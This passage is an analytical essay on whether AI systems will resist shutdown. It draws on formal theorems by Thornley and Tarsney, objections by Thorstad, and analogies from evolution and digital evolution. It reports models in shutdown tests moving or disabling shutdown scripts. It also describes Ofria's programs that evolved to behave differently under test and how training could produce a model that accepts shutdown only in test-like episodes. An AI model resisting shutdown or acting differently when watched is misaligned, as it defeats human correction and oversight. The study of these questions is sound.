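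Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on, and more rooms mean more counterparts. With nine such rooms, at most about one in ten compatible reward functions favours shutdown, ignoring ties. This repeats the toy count, but only for states outside the training data.

To get from the count to a probability, Krakovna and Kramar have to treat all the compatible reward functions as equally likely. Thorstad thinks this is plainly wrong for current systems. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake probably won't steal it, even though they have never faced that exact choice, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. AI systems also learn general features of situations and apply them to cases outside their training.

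Thorstad is right about this, and it can change the prediction greatly. Suppose half of all trained cleaning robots learn "do what people ask" and half learn "finish the cleaning whatever happens", with both goals fitting the training equally well. If people ask these robots to shut down in the new building, half will comply, however many new rooms there are. Counting reward functions room by room would have predicted that one in ten would comply.

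Thorstad's argument doesn't show that systems will accept shutdown. If a model has learned to work around error messages, as Palisade suspects, it may also work around shutdown notices. He agrees that having few shutdown requests in training could be a problem and that adding more might help. He denies only that the theorem is evidence for this problem.

### From preferring to stay on to preventing shutdown

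The counting results concern which outcome an agent prefers. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what an agent with such a preference will do about the shutdown button described earlier, when it can change the chance that the button is pressed but not what happens if it is or isn't pressed.

Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when it stays on, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what happens when it shuts down. Suppose an agent that discovers facts expects to find four if it stays on and one if it shuts down. The chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. On average, it then expects to find 2.5 facts if it leaves the button alone, 3.7 if it tries to prevent a press and 1.3 if it tries to cause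 one. The proof requires the six conditions in the table, but the agent doesn't have to calculate averages like these. Thornley goes through the conditions in search of one that developers could safely break.

| Condition on the agent | What he thinks of breaking it |
|---|---|
| Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | It shows some promise, but earlier designs of this type had flaws |
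| It thinks at least one step ahead | An agent that didn't would hardly be useful |
| It doesn't mind interfering with the button as such | It is a natural idea, but developers couldn't be sure the aversion was broad and strong enough |
| It doesn't mind moving probability between two equally good prospects | It may be feasible, but it is hard to see how it would help |
| If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z | It may be feasible, but it is hard to see how it would help |
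| It prefers a higher chance of the better prospect | An agent that didn't would act senselessly under uncertainty |

This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that useful agents will usually have one. Suppose a run can be short or long and can yield between zero and five facts, and that the agent prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are then 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare any two runs and its preferences are consistent, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs.

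He also proves that even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept a loss now to get the outcome it prefers later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Suppose an agent prefers finding four facts today and four tomorrow to finding four today and then shutting down, and is patient enough to prefer three today and six tomorrow to four on each day. It must then prefer three today and six tomorrow to four today followed by shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. Patience also makes agents more useful, so developers face a trade-off.

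Thornley takes the agent's preferences as given, without assuming anything about how training produces them or counting how many goals lead to each one. His theorems apply equally to agents that want to shut down. An agent that cared only about the number of facts would prefer the long run in 15 of the 36 pairs and the short run in another 15. The theorems therefore predict that useful agents will interfere with the button, but they predict self-preservation only if we also assume that longer runs usually contain more of what the agent wants. That assumption is plausible for an agent that discovers facts, but it is the old claim that staying on is useful, and Thornley doesn't prove it.

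Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley leaves out the request to shut down, which can be a warning. Suppose an agent values normal operation at 10, a disaster at −1,000 and being off at 0. If it puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, staying on is worth about 9. If someone urgently asks it to shut down and it raises its estimate to 5%, staying on is worth about −40. Thornley's theorem still holds, but it now implies that the agent will help people shut it down.

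This reply works only if the agent thinks the disaster is bad and the request is a sign of one. Thorstad is mainly concerned with shutdowns that would prevent a catastrophe, and the reply is strongest in those cases. If a company wants to switch a system off to save electricity, the request gives the agent little evidence about the risk of disaster, and the agent still values staying on at about 9.

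Thorstad has another reply for such cases. An agent that respects people's wishes may not mind touching the button when nobody has asked for anything, but may mind a great deal after a request. If it counts defying a request as a loss of 20, it will comply even when the request is only about electricity. Such an agent breaks Thornley's condition about not minding interference. Thornley doubts that developers could confirm that they had trained this attitude in firmly enough, and says that nobody yet knows how to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of that and still care enough about people to heed an emphatic warning. He compares it with his dog, which sometimes disobeys but won't eat him. The comparison is partly fair, but dogs have been bred for thousands of years to live with people, and there is no similar record for advanced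 AI agents.

### Random goals and the definition of power

Gallow, who found some biases even among randomly chosen desires, doesn't think power-seeking is a goal most agents share. He warns that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then more of it is always useful, but we can't infer from this what agents will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes this warning and tries to answer it with a definition that doesn't mention the agent's own ends. He also names Nate Sharadin as a sceptic about instrumental convergence arguments more generally.

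Tarsney says that an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He then imagines an agent that maximises expected utility, with randomly drawn utilities. The draw favours no outcome in advance and can produce any pattern of utilities, though it almost never leaves the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

On this definition, survival nearly always gives an agent more power. By doing nothing, a living agent can get the same result as if it were dead, and it usually has other options too. Suppose the world without the agent would produce outcome A with probability 50%, B with 30% and C with 20%, and that by surviving the agent can move ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. If it likes C best and A least, it can raise C to 30% and lower A to 40%. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes can gain in the same way,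 so it prefers to survive.

This result is much stronger than the three quarters in the toy count, and it is the best formal support for "almost any objective". It is also substantive, because an agent that gains from survival will give up something to secure it, though perhaps not much. For example, if the agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, survival might be worth only 0.1 to it, and it won't resist shutdown if that means giving up more than 0.1.

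The argument also assumes that staying alive and doing nothing has the same effects as being dead, which Tarsney acknowledges is an idealisation. An idle AI system still uses electricity and occupies computers that people could use for something else. An agent that cares about saving those resources, and has little left to do, may prefer to be off.

Real choices also tend to offer different kinds of power rather than more or less of it. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes should take the first option and rule out the bad one, because it then gets what it wants for certain, compared with a probability of 5/6 under the second.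 An agent that is happy with only one outcome should take the second, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option a random agent is more likely to take depends on how common each kind of agent is. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose.

He thinks the prediction is more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such an agent could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, which would serve almost any goal very well. He thinks the prediction may be of little use in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. This probably applies to shutdown too, since a system that could shape much of the future by staying on has far more to lose than one that can only shift a few probabilities slightly.

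Agents might also dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power for its own sake than to like it, so on balance agents may still lean towards power. That is reasonable when we know nothing about the agent, but developers who train a system to accept shutdown make one attitude more likely than the other. Tarsney also says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

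### Counting reward functions and predicting trained systems

These theorems answer the objection from LeCun, Zador and Boudry that self-preservation is particular to creatures that evolved. The agents in the proofs did not evolve and have no instincts, yet many of them still do better by avoiding shutdown. An agent that pursues a suitable goal well enough therefore has an incentive to stay on.

Even if a large share of possible goals favour staying on, training won't necessarily be likely to produce one of them. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no questions and a network trains on ten of them. There are 1,024 ways to answer the remaining ten, and all of them fit the training equally well. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would get about five of the ten right. Trained networks often do much better than that on new examples similar to the ones they have seen,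 so the possibilities that fit the training aren't all equally likely. This is a serious problem for any prediction, about shutdown or anything else, that gives every possibility equal weight.

Turner's essay on reward and optimisation shows that he has moved away from the idea that trained agents maximise a reward function. If he is right, the share of reward functions that favour staying on may not be the right thing to measure.

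Counting goals could still help if we knew how strongly training favours some over others. In the toy example, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of staying on. Suppose training is 20 times as likely to produce each goal that makes the system accept shutdown as each goal that makes it resist. The odds then become 20 to 3 in favour of accepting, a probability of about 87%. With 999 places to go instead of three, the same training would give only a 2% chance of acceptance.

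But nobody has measured that factor of 20, and the number of places depends partly on how someone chooses to count them. Dividing each of the robot's three places into 100 spots changes the odds from 3:1 to 300:1, even though the robot, its training and its behaviour stay the same.

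## What organisms and digital evolution show about survival as a byproduct

We can't learn which objectives an optimising process will produce by counting the possible ones. Natural selection is one such process, and we can inspect its results. It favours only the spread of genes, yet nearly every organism avoids harm. Bacteria swim away from toxic chemicals, worms pull back from heat and rabbits run from foxes.

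Suppose a small animal takes 100 days to grow up and breed, with a 1% risk of death each day. About 37% of these animals live long enough to breed. A gene that halves the daily risk raises the figure to 61%, so its carriers leave about 65% more offspring. The gene spreads because of the extra offspring, and the longer lives are a byproduct. Boudry gives a similar account in his essay for Human Progress. He says organisms don't need to want to spread their genes, because they evolved more immediate goals, chiefly staying alive, that usually led to offspring.

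An optimising process can therefore produce self-preservation while favouring something else. But a dead animal has no more offspring, so death before breeding always counts against it, while being off may not count against a neural network in the same way. *Why does advanced AI want not to be shut down*, a forum post, argues that adding a constant to the error could turn a system that wants to be on into one that wants to be off, without changing training. The constant does leave the slope of the error unchanged, since (w − 3)² and (w − 3)² + 100, for example, both have a slope of 4 at w = 5.

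This point is fair for next-word prediction, where the error doesn't measure anything about being off. The post extends it to reinforcement learning, but Martin and colleagues' result about shifting every reward up or down shows that it can fail there. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* describes shutdown resistance as a predictable consequence of how developers train AI systems, one that requires no evolved will to live. The animal case supports that description only where the system loses reward by stopping early.

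### Why bodies wear out

Natural selection only weakly favours an animal that never ages, even though such an animal could go on breeding. The biologist Peter Medawar explained why in 1952. Predators, accidents and infections kill animals whether or not they age. If these causes kill 10% of a population each year, about 35% of newborns reach age 10, 12% reach age 20 and 1.5% reach age 40, even if their health never declines.

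Suppose the population stays the same size, and each animal has a 90% chance of surviving each year and produces offspring at a steady rate until it dies. A gene that kills its carriers at age 5 then reduces their expected offspring by 59%. One that kills them at 20 reduces the total by 12%, and one that kills them at 40 reduces it by only 1.5%. Selection removes the first gene quickly but acts so weakly on the last that harmful effects late in life can build up over the generations. The survival rate works like a yearly discount factor of 0.9. Offspring at age 20 count for little because the animal will probably be dead by then.

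A gene that shortens life can also spread if it is useful at an earlier age, as the biologist George Williams argued in 1957. If the gene that kills at 20 also raises the number of offspring before that age by 15%, its carriers have 0.878 × 1.15 = 1.01 times as many offspring as animals without it, which is enough for the gene to spread.

In 1966 W. D. Hamilton, another evolutionary biologist, derived the general rule that the strength of selection against a risk of death at a given age depends on how much of the population's reproduction happens after that age. Selection is strongest until breeding begins, then weakens, and reaches zero when animals can no longer have offspring or help their relatives.

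Field evidence on whether outside dangers lead to the evolution of faster ageing is mixed. In 1993 Steven Austad reported that opossums on an island with few predators aged more slowly than those on the mainland, as expected from Medawar's argument. But in 2004 David Reznick and colleagues found that guppies from streams with many predators did not age faster than those from safer streams. Predators leave more food for the survivors by reducing their numbers, and they remove weak animals first, so a higher death rate doesn't always favour faster ageing.

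Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn once and die within weeks. Suppose a female can lay 4,000 eggs if she uses up all her reserves, or 3,500 if she keeps enough to attempt the journey back to sea. If she has a 5% chance of returning to lay another 3,500, keeping some reserves gives her an average of 3,675 eggs, so she does better to use them all. With a 20% chance, the average would be 4,200, and keeping some would be better. Some Atlantic salmon survive and spawn again.

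### Dying for relatives

An animal can also spread its genes by helping relatives that carry copies of them. Under Hamilton's rule, published in 1964, selection favours such help when rb > c. Here c is the number of offspring the animal gives up, b is the number of extra offspring its relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene through common descent. For full siblings in most animals, r is 1/2.

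Suppose an animal can either live and have two more offspring or die defending its full siblings. Full siblings have a relatedness (r) of 1/2, so selection favours the sacrifice if it gives them more than four extra offspring between them, because 1/2 × 4 = 2. For half-siblings, with r = 1/4, the threshold is eight. If the animal is old and can expect only 0.2 more offspring, more than 0.4 extra offspring for its full siblings is enough.

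Honeybee workers rarely lay eggs, so a worker that dies gives up almost no offspring of her own. When she stings a mammal, her barbed sting stays in its skin and tears out part of her abdomen, which kills her. The hive loses the work she would have done in her remaining weeks, but if the sting protects the queen, who is her mother, the queen can go on producing offspring that share many of the worker's genes.

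Cells in an animal's body have an even stronger genetic reason for self-sacrifice. They carry almost exactly the same genes as the animal's eggs or sperm, so r is close to 1. Human fingers separate in the womb partly because the cells between them destroy themselves, and cells with badly damaged DNA often do the same. A cell that has lost this ability may leave more copies of itself inside the body and become a cancer, but its line usually ends when the body dies.

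Natural selection doesn't reliably protect a species either. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a forum post, measures evolution's success by the number of gene copies. A commenter replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, even at the expense of the species. Suppose individuals leave 1.2 offspring each, and a new gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers. Once everyone has the gene, however, it lowers everyone's number of offspring by 30%. Each individual then leaves 1.2 × 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.92 offspring, and the population shrinks. The post's author answered that selection between larger groups works against such genes. That can happen, but the commenter thought most selection takes place within a species.

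Boudry mentions the honeybee that dies after stinging and the male praying mantis that a female eats after mating as exceptions to the usual pattern of staying alive. The mantis may be a poor example, since males often approach hungry females with caution. Ageing suggests that these exceptions are part of a wider pattern. In all these cases, an organism's efforts to survive are limited by how much survival helps spread its genes. If AI training works in a similar way, it should favour self-preservation only while there is more reward to collect and no replacement would collect it just as well.

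### How fear and pain stand in for reproduction

A mouse can detect heat, tissue damage and a large shape moving towards it, but it can't work out how its next step will affect its number of descendants. Genes that connected those signals to flight or withdrawal spread because, on average, their carriers left more offspring.

When a child touches a hot stove, a reflex through the spinal cord pulls the hand away before the child feels anything. The pain that follows makes the child avoid the stove afterwards. Fear acts earlier, making an animal avoid a danger before being hurt. Pain and fear are both proxies, meaning that they respond to something that usually accompanied reproductive success rather than to reproductive success itself.

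*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument about food. Squirrels hoard nuts without needing to know that winter is coming. Their ancestors had to survive winters long before any squirrel could plan for them, and evolution could produce an urge to hide nuts much more easily than a brain that understood seasons, hunger and mating. The urge is crude, and studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced.

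A drive that evolved as a proxy for reproduction can persist after it stops serving that purpose. A neutered cat can no longer reproduce, but it runs from a dog as fast as any other cat. People who have decided against having children still look before crossing the road. If survival were only a means to reproduction for them, both should care much less about it. Selection has in effect made survival something that animals pursue for its own sake.

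Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent does something similar, since it strengthens whatever mechanisms most easily produce useful behaviour. Their example in *If Anyone Builds It* is a model that acquires an impulse to flatter users because they give flattery higher ratings, even when it harms them.

This comparison supports the claim that a trained system can have goals that were not part of its training signal, but not that survival will be one of them. Fear and pain respond to injury because injury often stopped animals from breeding. A coding model mostly fails because its program crashes or its answer is wrong. If it acquires something like fear, the most likely trigger is a failed test. Shutdown is a plausible trigger only if it often reduced the model's reward in training. Gemini accepted shutdown after submitting its answers, which fits this account. A general fear of shutdown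 should have lasted beyond the task, just as a neutered cat still fears dogs.

Evolution and gradient descent also produce their proxies in different ways. Genes can't specify what to do in every situation, so they build a brain that learns during life, partly from pain. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, so it can shape the model's answers without creating an internal signal that continues to penalise damage after training.

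*Evolution Solved Alignment* is more optimistic about proxies. People have used contraception for at least 5,000 years, but by its measure humans are still over 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. Several commenters replied that the people with the most control over how many children they have often choose to have few. A proxy can serve the criterion well across a population but badly in many individuals, so both sides could be right. The individual failures are more relevant than the average to someone deciding whether to trust a particular AI system.

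Russell thinks AI systems can acquire our proxies by copying us. At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit, he said that developers had switched around 2020 from building rational agents to producing "imitation humans". The people whose words these systems train on want to stay alive, find a spouse and gain power, so he expects the systems to have the same objectives. He said "we know for a fact" that current systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation, but the tests he cites show only behaviour, which habit or role-play could also produce. Human writing also describes soldiers who die for their comrades and old people who accept death calmly, so imitation need not lead to resistance.

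### Whether a built-in drive is stronger

LeCun said in the 2019 debate that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. As evidence he mentioned orangutans, which live mostly alone and don't try to dominate others, although dominance would presumably help them get what they want. But adult males do fight over females, and an animal that lives mostly alone gains little from ruling others. An orangutan also may not be able to work out that power would be useful in the long run, so its behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that can.

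People who can't feel pain are better evidence for LeCun. The surgeon Paul Brand treated leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and kept injuring them. His memoir describes how his team fitted patients with sensors that warned them when they pressed too hard. The patients knew what the warning meant and wanted to keep their fingers, but when they were busy they often ignored it, which is hard to do with real pain. When the team replaced the warning with an electric shock elsewhere on the body, patients switched the device off before doing something that would trigger a shock, which they couldn't have done with real pain.

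But people also accept surgery and chemotherapy because they expect to live longer. Most adults spend much of their lives earning money, which is useful almost entirely for what it buys. In these cases people pursue an instrumental goal for years despite tiredness, fear and pain.

The difference seems to depend on how clearly people see the benefit, how soon it comes and what competes with it. Brand's patients had a job to do and faced a small, uncertain risk to their fingers, whereas a cancer patient faces a large and obvious one. LeCun's remark therefore describes many human choices fairly well, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI systems. In humans, instrumental goals compete with hunger, pain and laziness, which a trained agent may not have. An agent's goal of staying on would instead compete with whatever else training had strengthened, such as following instructions.

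An instrumental goal would also be easier to remove than a built-in fear, because it lapses when the task is done, while the fear would remain. Animals support LeCun's side of the 2019 debate on this point, since their survival drive is so persistent largely because it no longer depends on the purpose it evolved to serve.

### Staying on and staying alive

Peter J. Marshall, a professor of psychology and neuroscience, argued in *The Conversation* in 2026 that shutdown resistance differs from an animal's struggle to live. He was responding partly to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim to *The Economist* that survival is the first thing practically any entity learns as it develops. The Romanian news site Digi24 reported on Marshall's article.

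Marshall replies that natural selection works over generations and doesn't put an instruction to stay alive in an individual rabbit. Even if AI systems went through a similar process, we couldn't infer from that alone what continuing to run means for any one of them.

He then considers a rabbit that no fox is chasing. It still breathes, digests food, regulates its temperature, repairs tissue and fights infections. This activity also rebuilds the parts that carry it out. For example, the gut lining absorbs food, and the rabbit uses that food to rebuild the lining every few days. For Marshall, being alive is this activity itself, not a result of it, and death is the irreversible end of the activity.

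An AI system doesn't maintain itself in this way. In the shutdown tests, models moved or renamed the shutdown script, changed its permissions or replaced it with something harmless, and then went on with their task. They didn't build or repair the computers they ran on, which people had designed and kept running. Marshall concludes that staying on is not the same as staying alive. He compares the models with a robot vacuum cleaner, which keeps itself working by returning to its charger and doesn't alarm anyone. He still thinks shutdown resistance can be dangerous, but denies that it shows a desire to survive.

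The argument works well against Harari, but it doesn't affect the instrumental case, which never relied on a body that rebuilds itself.

Marshall's distinction helps explain why animals need lasting drives. A rabbit starves unless it keeps acting on its own behalf, whereas a model can do nothing and stay intact as long as somebody stores its weights. That difference would shrink if a system had to earn money to pay for its own computers, because inactivity would then end it too.

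The difference between being off and being dead is also unclear in some organisms. Bacterial spores can stop almost all activity for years and start again when conditions improve. Natural selection produced the tough coat that protects a spore, even if, as Marshall could say, the spore is only waiting to be alive. Evolution can therefore favour protection in something that doesn't constantly repair itself, as long as it leaves descendants.

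### Programs that evaded a test

Researchers can recreate selection inside a computer, where they control the conditions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from such research. In one of them, Charles Ofria was studying programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster.

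Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, separately from any increase in copying speed, so he set the system to pause at each mutation and measure the new program's copying speed in an isolated test. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed level at first but then began to rise again.

This happened because the test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. They therefore seemed not to copy at all in the test. Outside it, they copied faster than before. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, although nothing in the programs represented the fact that they were in a test.

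The trait could have arisen in two steps. First, a mutation makes a program stop copying on the test inputs. The rule deletes only faster mutants, so this one stays, and it still copies normally in the main environment because the test inputs don't occur there. Later, a second mutation makes the program copy faster in the main environment. Neither parent nor mutant copies in the test, so the mutant is no faster there and passes. If it copies 10% faster than its rivals in each generation, its descendants can grow from one in a thousand to more than half the population in 73 generations.

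Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and a mutant that passed could then copy itself faster. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

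This is a clear case of survival as a byproduct. Nobody rewarded the programs for passing the test, and they had no fear or plan. But like animals, they met Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The test also resembled a predator, because deletion ended a program's lineage.

In other stories from the collection, nothing a creature does can change how long it lasts. In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for their average speed over a lifetime of ten seconds. Some evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, which briefly gave them a high speed. They exploited the measure much as Ofria's programs exploited his test. But every creature got its ten seconds whatever it did, so self-protection gave no selective advantage.

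| | Animals | Ofria's programs | Sims's creatures | Usual training of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Many individuals | Many programs | Many creatures | One set of parameters, changed step by step |
| Source of changes | Undirected mutation | Undirected mutation | Undirected mutation | Steps calculated from the loss or reward |
| What counts as success | Descendants | Copies | Speed over ten seconds | A score that developers choose |
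| Effect of an early end | No more descendants | No more copies | None is possible | None, unless it reduces the reward |

A language model in training doesn't reproduce, but copying may not be necessary for one part of Ofria's result, that the organisms behaved differently in the test than in the main environment. Selection favoured fast copying in the main environment, while the test punished it. Developers could create the same combination if they rewarded finished tasks in most episodes, including those where the model worked around an interruption, and penalised shutdown resistance only in a few that were easy to recognise. Gradient descent could then produce a model that accepts shutdown in episodes that look like tests and works around it in the rest.

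## What evolutionary timescales say about how hard agency is

Natural selection took billions of years to produce animals that can plan, which suggests that agency is hard to produce and won't appear in AI systems unless developers aim for it. But cells were probably swimming away from harm long before any animal could plan, so self-protection seems easy to produce, and AI systems might acquire it well before they have general intelligence.

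### When self-protection and planning appeared

The oldest events are the hardest to date. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) dates the earliest claimed chemical traces of life to about 3.7 billion years ago. Edmund Moody and colleagues estimated in 2024, from differences between genes, that the last common ancestor of everything alive today lived about 4.2 billion years ago. No fossil shows how early bacteria steered, but the genes for steering are so widespread among bacteria that they are probably more than two billion years old.

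Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, say that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Planning leaves no fossils, so its age has to be estimated from living animals. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans saved tools they would need hours later, and the common ancestor of these apes lived about 14 million years ago. Some crows also seem to plan. If crows and apes inherited this ability from their common ancestor, it is about 300 million years old, but it may well have evolved separately in the two lines.

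| Event | Approximate date | Share of Earth's history already over |
|---|---|---|
| First life | 3.7 to 4.2 billion years ago | 7% to 19% |
| Bacteria that swim away from harm | Probably more than 2 billion years ago | Less than 56% |
| First nervous systems | 560 million to 1 billion years ago | 78% to 88% |
| First animals that plan | 14 to 300 million years ago | 93% to 99.7% |
| *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 years ago | 99.99% |

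### Two meanings of agency

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and then sets off in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the chemicals around it with those it met a few seconds earlier. If a harmful chemical is getting weaker, it tumbles less often, so its runs away from the chemical last longer. Suppose it swims 20 micrometres a second, and half its runs take it away from a toxin for two seconds each, while the other half take it towards the toxin for one second each. After 100 runs it is a millimetre further away, about 500 times its own length.

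A bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical is preserving itself, but it isn't an agent in the sense of choosing actions for their expected consequences. If an experimenter arranged for the chemical to get weaker towards boiling water, the bacterium would still swim that way. An orangutan that keeps a tool overnight, by contrast, seems to act on a prediction about the next day.

Some argue that agency is hard to evolve because it took billions of years to appear, but this argument is about planning like an orangutan's. The argument that self-protection is easy to evolve because it appeared early is about reflexes like a bacterium's, which count as agency only in the looser sense that Deep Dish applies to amoebas. The two arguments are compatible, because reflexes that avoid harm could be easy to evolve even if planning is hard.

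Neither argument transfers easily to AI. A reflex protects against a danger that keeps returning in the same form, so its nearest equivalent in a language model is a habit such as retrying a failed command. To resist a shutdown announced in an email, a system has to understand the email. Language models learned to understand emails without first having anything like a bacterium's reflexes, so they acquired these abilities in a different order from animals. Animals also walked for hundreds of millions of years before humans played chess, whereas a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when robots could barely walk.

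A long wait also can't show that agency won't appear unasked, because planning itself evolved only as a way of leaving more offspring.

### Why the wait is weak evidence of difficulty

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't tell us whether the share of planets with life where it evolves is closer to half or to one in a trillion. In either case, everyone who wondered how intelligence evolved would live on a planet where it had. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and illustrate it with a scenario in which intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000.

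In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that it evolves on a few planets only by luck. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of ten billion years. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have expected to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter saw no connection between the time intelligence usually takes to evolve and the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two matched. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls a step in evolution "hard" if it was unlikely to happen in the time available.

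On Carter's account, the time a hard step took is almost no evidence of how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom explain this with an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people pick locks by trial and error and we hear only from those who succeed within an hour. If a lock takes ten hours on average, those who succeed in time will have needed about 29.5 minutes on average. If it takes a million hours, almost nobody will succeed in time, but those who do will have needed 30 minutes on average.

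The time Earth has left as a habitable planet limits how many hard steps there can have been. More recent estimates put it at about another billion years, so humans arrived after roughly 80% of the available time. If evolution needs *n* hard steps in a row, the chance of finishing that early, among planets that finish while still habitable, is about 0.8 to the power *n*. That is 21% for seven steps but about two in ten billion for 100, so luck can't have sped up every stage of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that probably at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

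Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. It is not evidence under the self-sampling assumption, which says people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. The self-indication assumption says people should also favour theories on which there are more observers like them. If we initially give equal odds to intelligence evolving on one planet in ten and on one in ten million, this makes the easier case a million times more likely than the harder one. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

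Abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry are better evidence, because our existence didn't depend on them. Octopuses, crows and elephants all learn well and use tools, and their last common ancestors with us had much simpler brains. This suggests that such abilities aren't extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that the shared ancestors may already have had some rare, lucky feature, and that an octopus's kind of intelligence may not lead to ours.

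The same test supports the view that simple self-protection is easy. Bacteria, the single-celled archaea and complex cells such as sperm swim with three unrelated kinds of machinery. The ability to move to a better place probably evolved several times, and human existence didn't require all three.

### The 2025 reassessment

Mills and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2025) question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five common candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Researchers usually consider these improbable because each seems to have happened only once.

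An evolutionary event can seem unique because the other lineages in which it happened died out. The ancestor of plants and algae took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know they had existed.

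An early success can also prevent later ones. The first organisms to use a new resource may leave too little of it for latecomers, or may change the environment so much that the same step can't happen again. Photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. Humans may have driven other species with similar abilities to extinction.

Carter said a long delay was hard to explain if intelligence evolves easily. Mills and colleagues suggest that low oxygen caused the delay. They estimate that people need at least 53% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until 400 to 420 million years ago, about 91% of the way through Earth's history so far. After that, humans or something like them could have evolved fairly quickly.

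They don't claim to have refuted Carter's model, and they admit that their own requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, though nobody knows whether it was. But if they are right, much of the four-billion-year wait was the time it took for the atmosphere to change. AI developers don't have to wait for that, so the delay would be very weak evidence about how hard it is to build a planner.

### How much natural selection learns in a generation

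The speed of a search also depends on how much information it gets from each trial. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* measures this in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities. If two parents have four offspring and only two survive to breed, selection supplies at most one bit. If they have 16 and two survive, it supplies at most three.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit, which he first derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring on average, the useful information in a species' bodies and behaviour can grow by at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run. All traits share this total, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, the last two million years of human evolution would have added at most 80,000 bits, or about ten kilobytes, to the design of the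 brain.

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex raises the limit greatly. In his model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With 10,000 sites set at random, individuals average about 5,000 good ones, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the fitter half breed, the parents average about 40 more. Recombination, which mixes the parents' genes in their offspring, then restores much of the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. The gain per generation is therefore of the order of √G bits, compared with roughly one bit from mutation alone.

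Worden objects that fitness doesn't add up like this. A cell may need a chain of enzymes, and if one fails, the others are useless. This is true of many complex organs, but not of every trait. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) finds that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on many sites, as it often does on traits that depend on many genes. This gives MacKay's picture some support. The paper also proves a more general limit, which rises with the size of the population and with how much its members differ in fitness.

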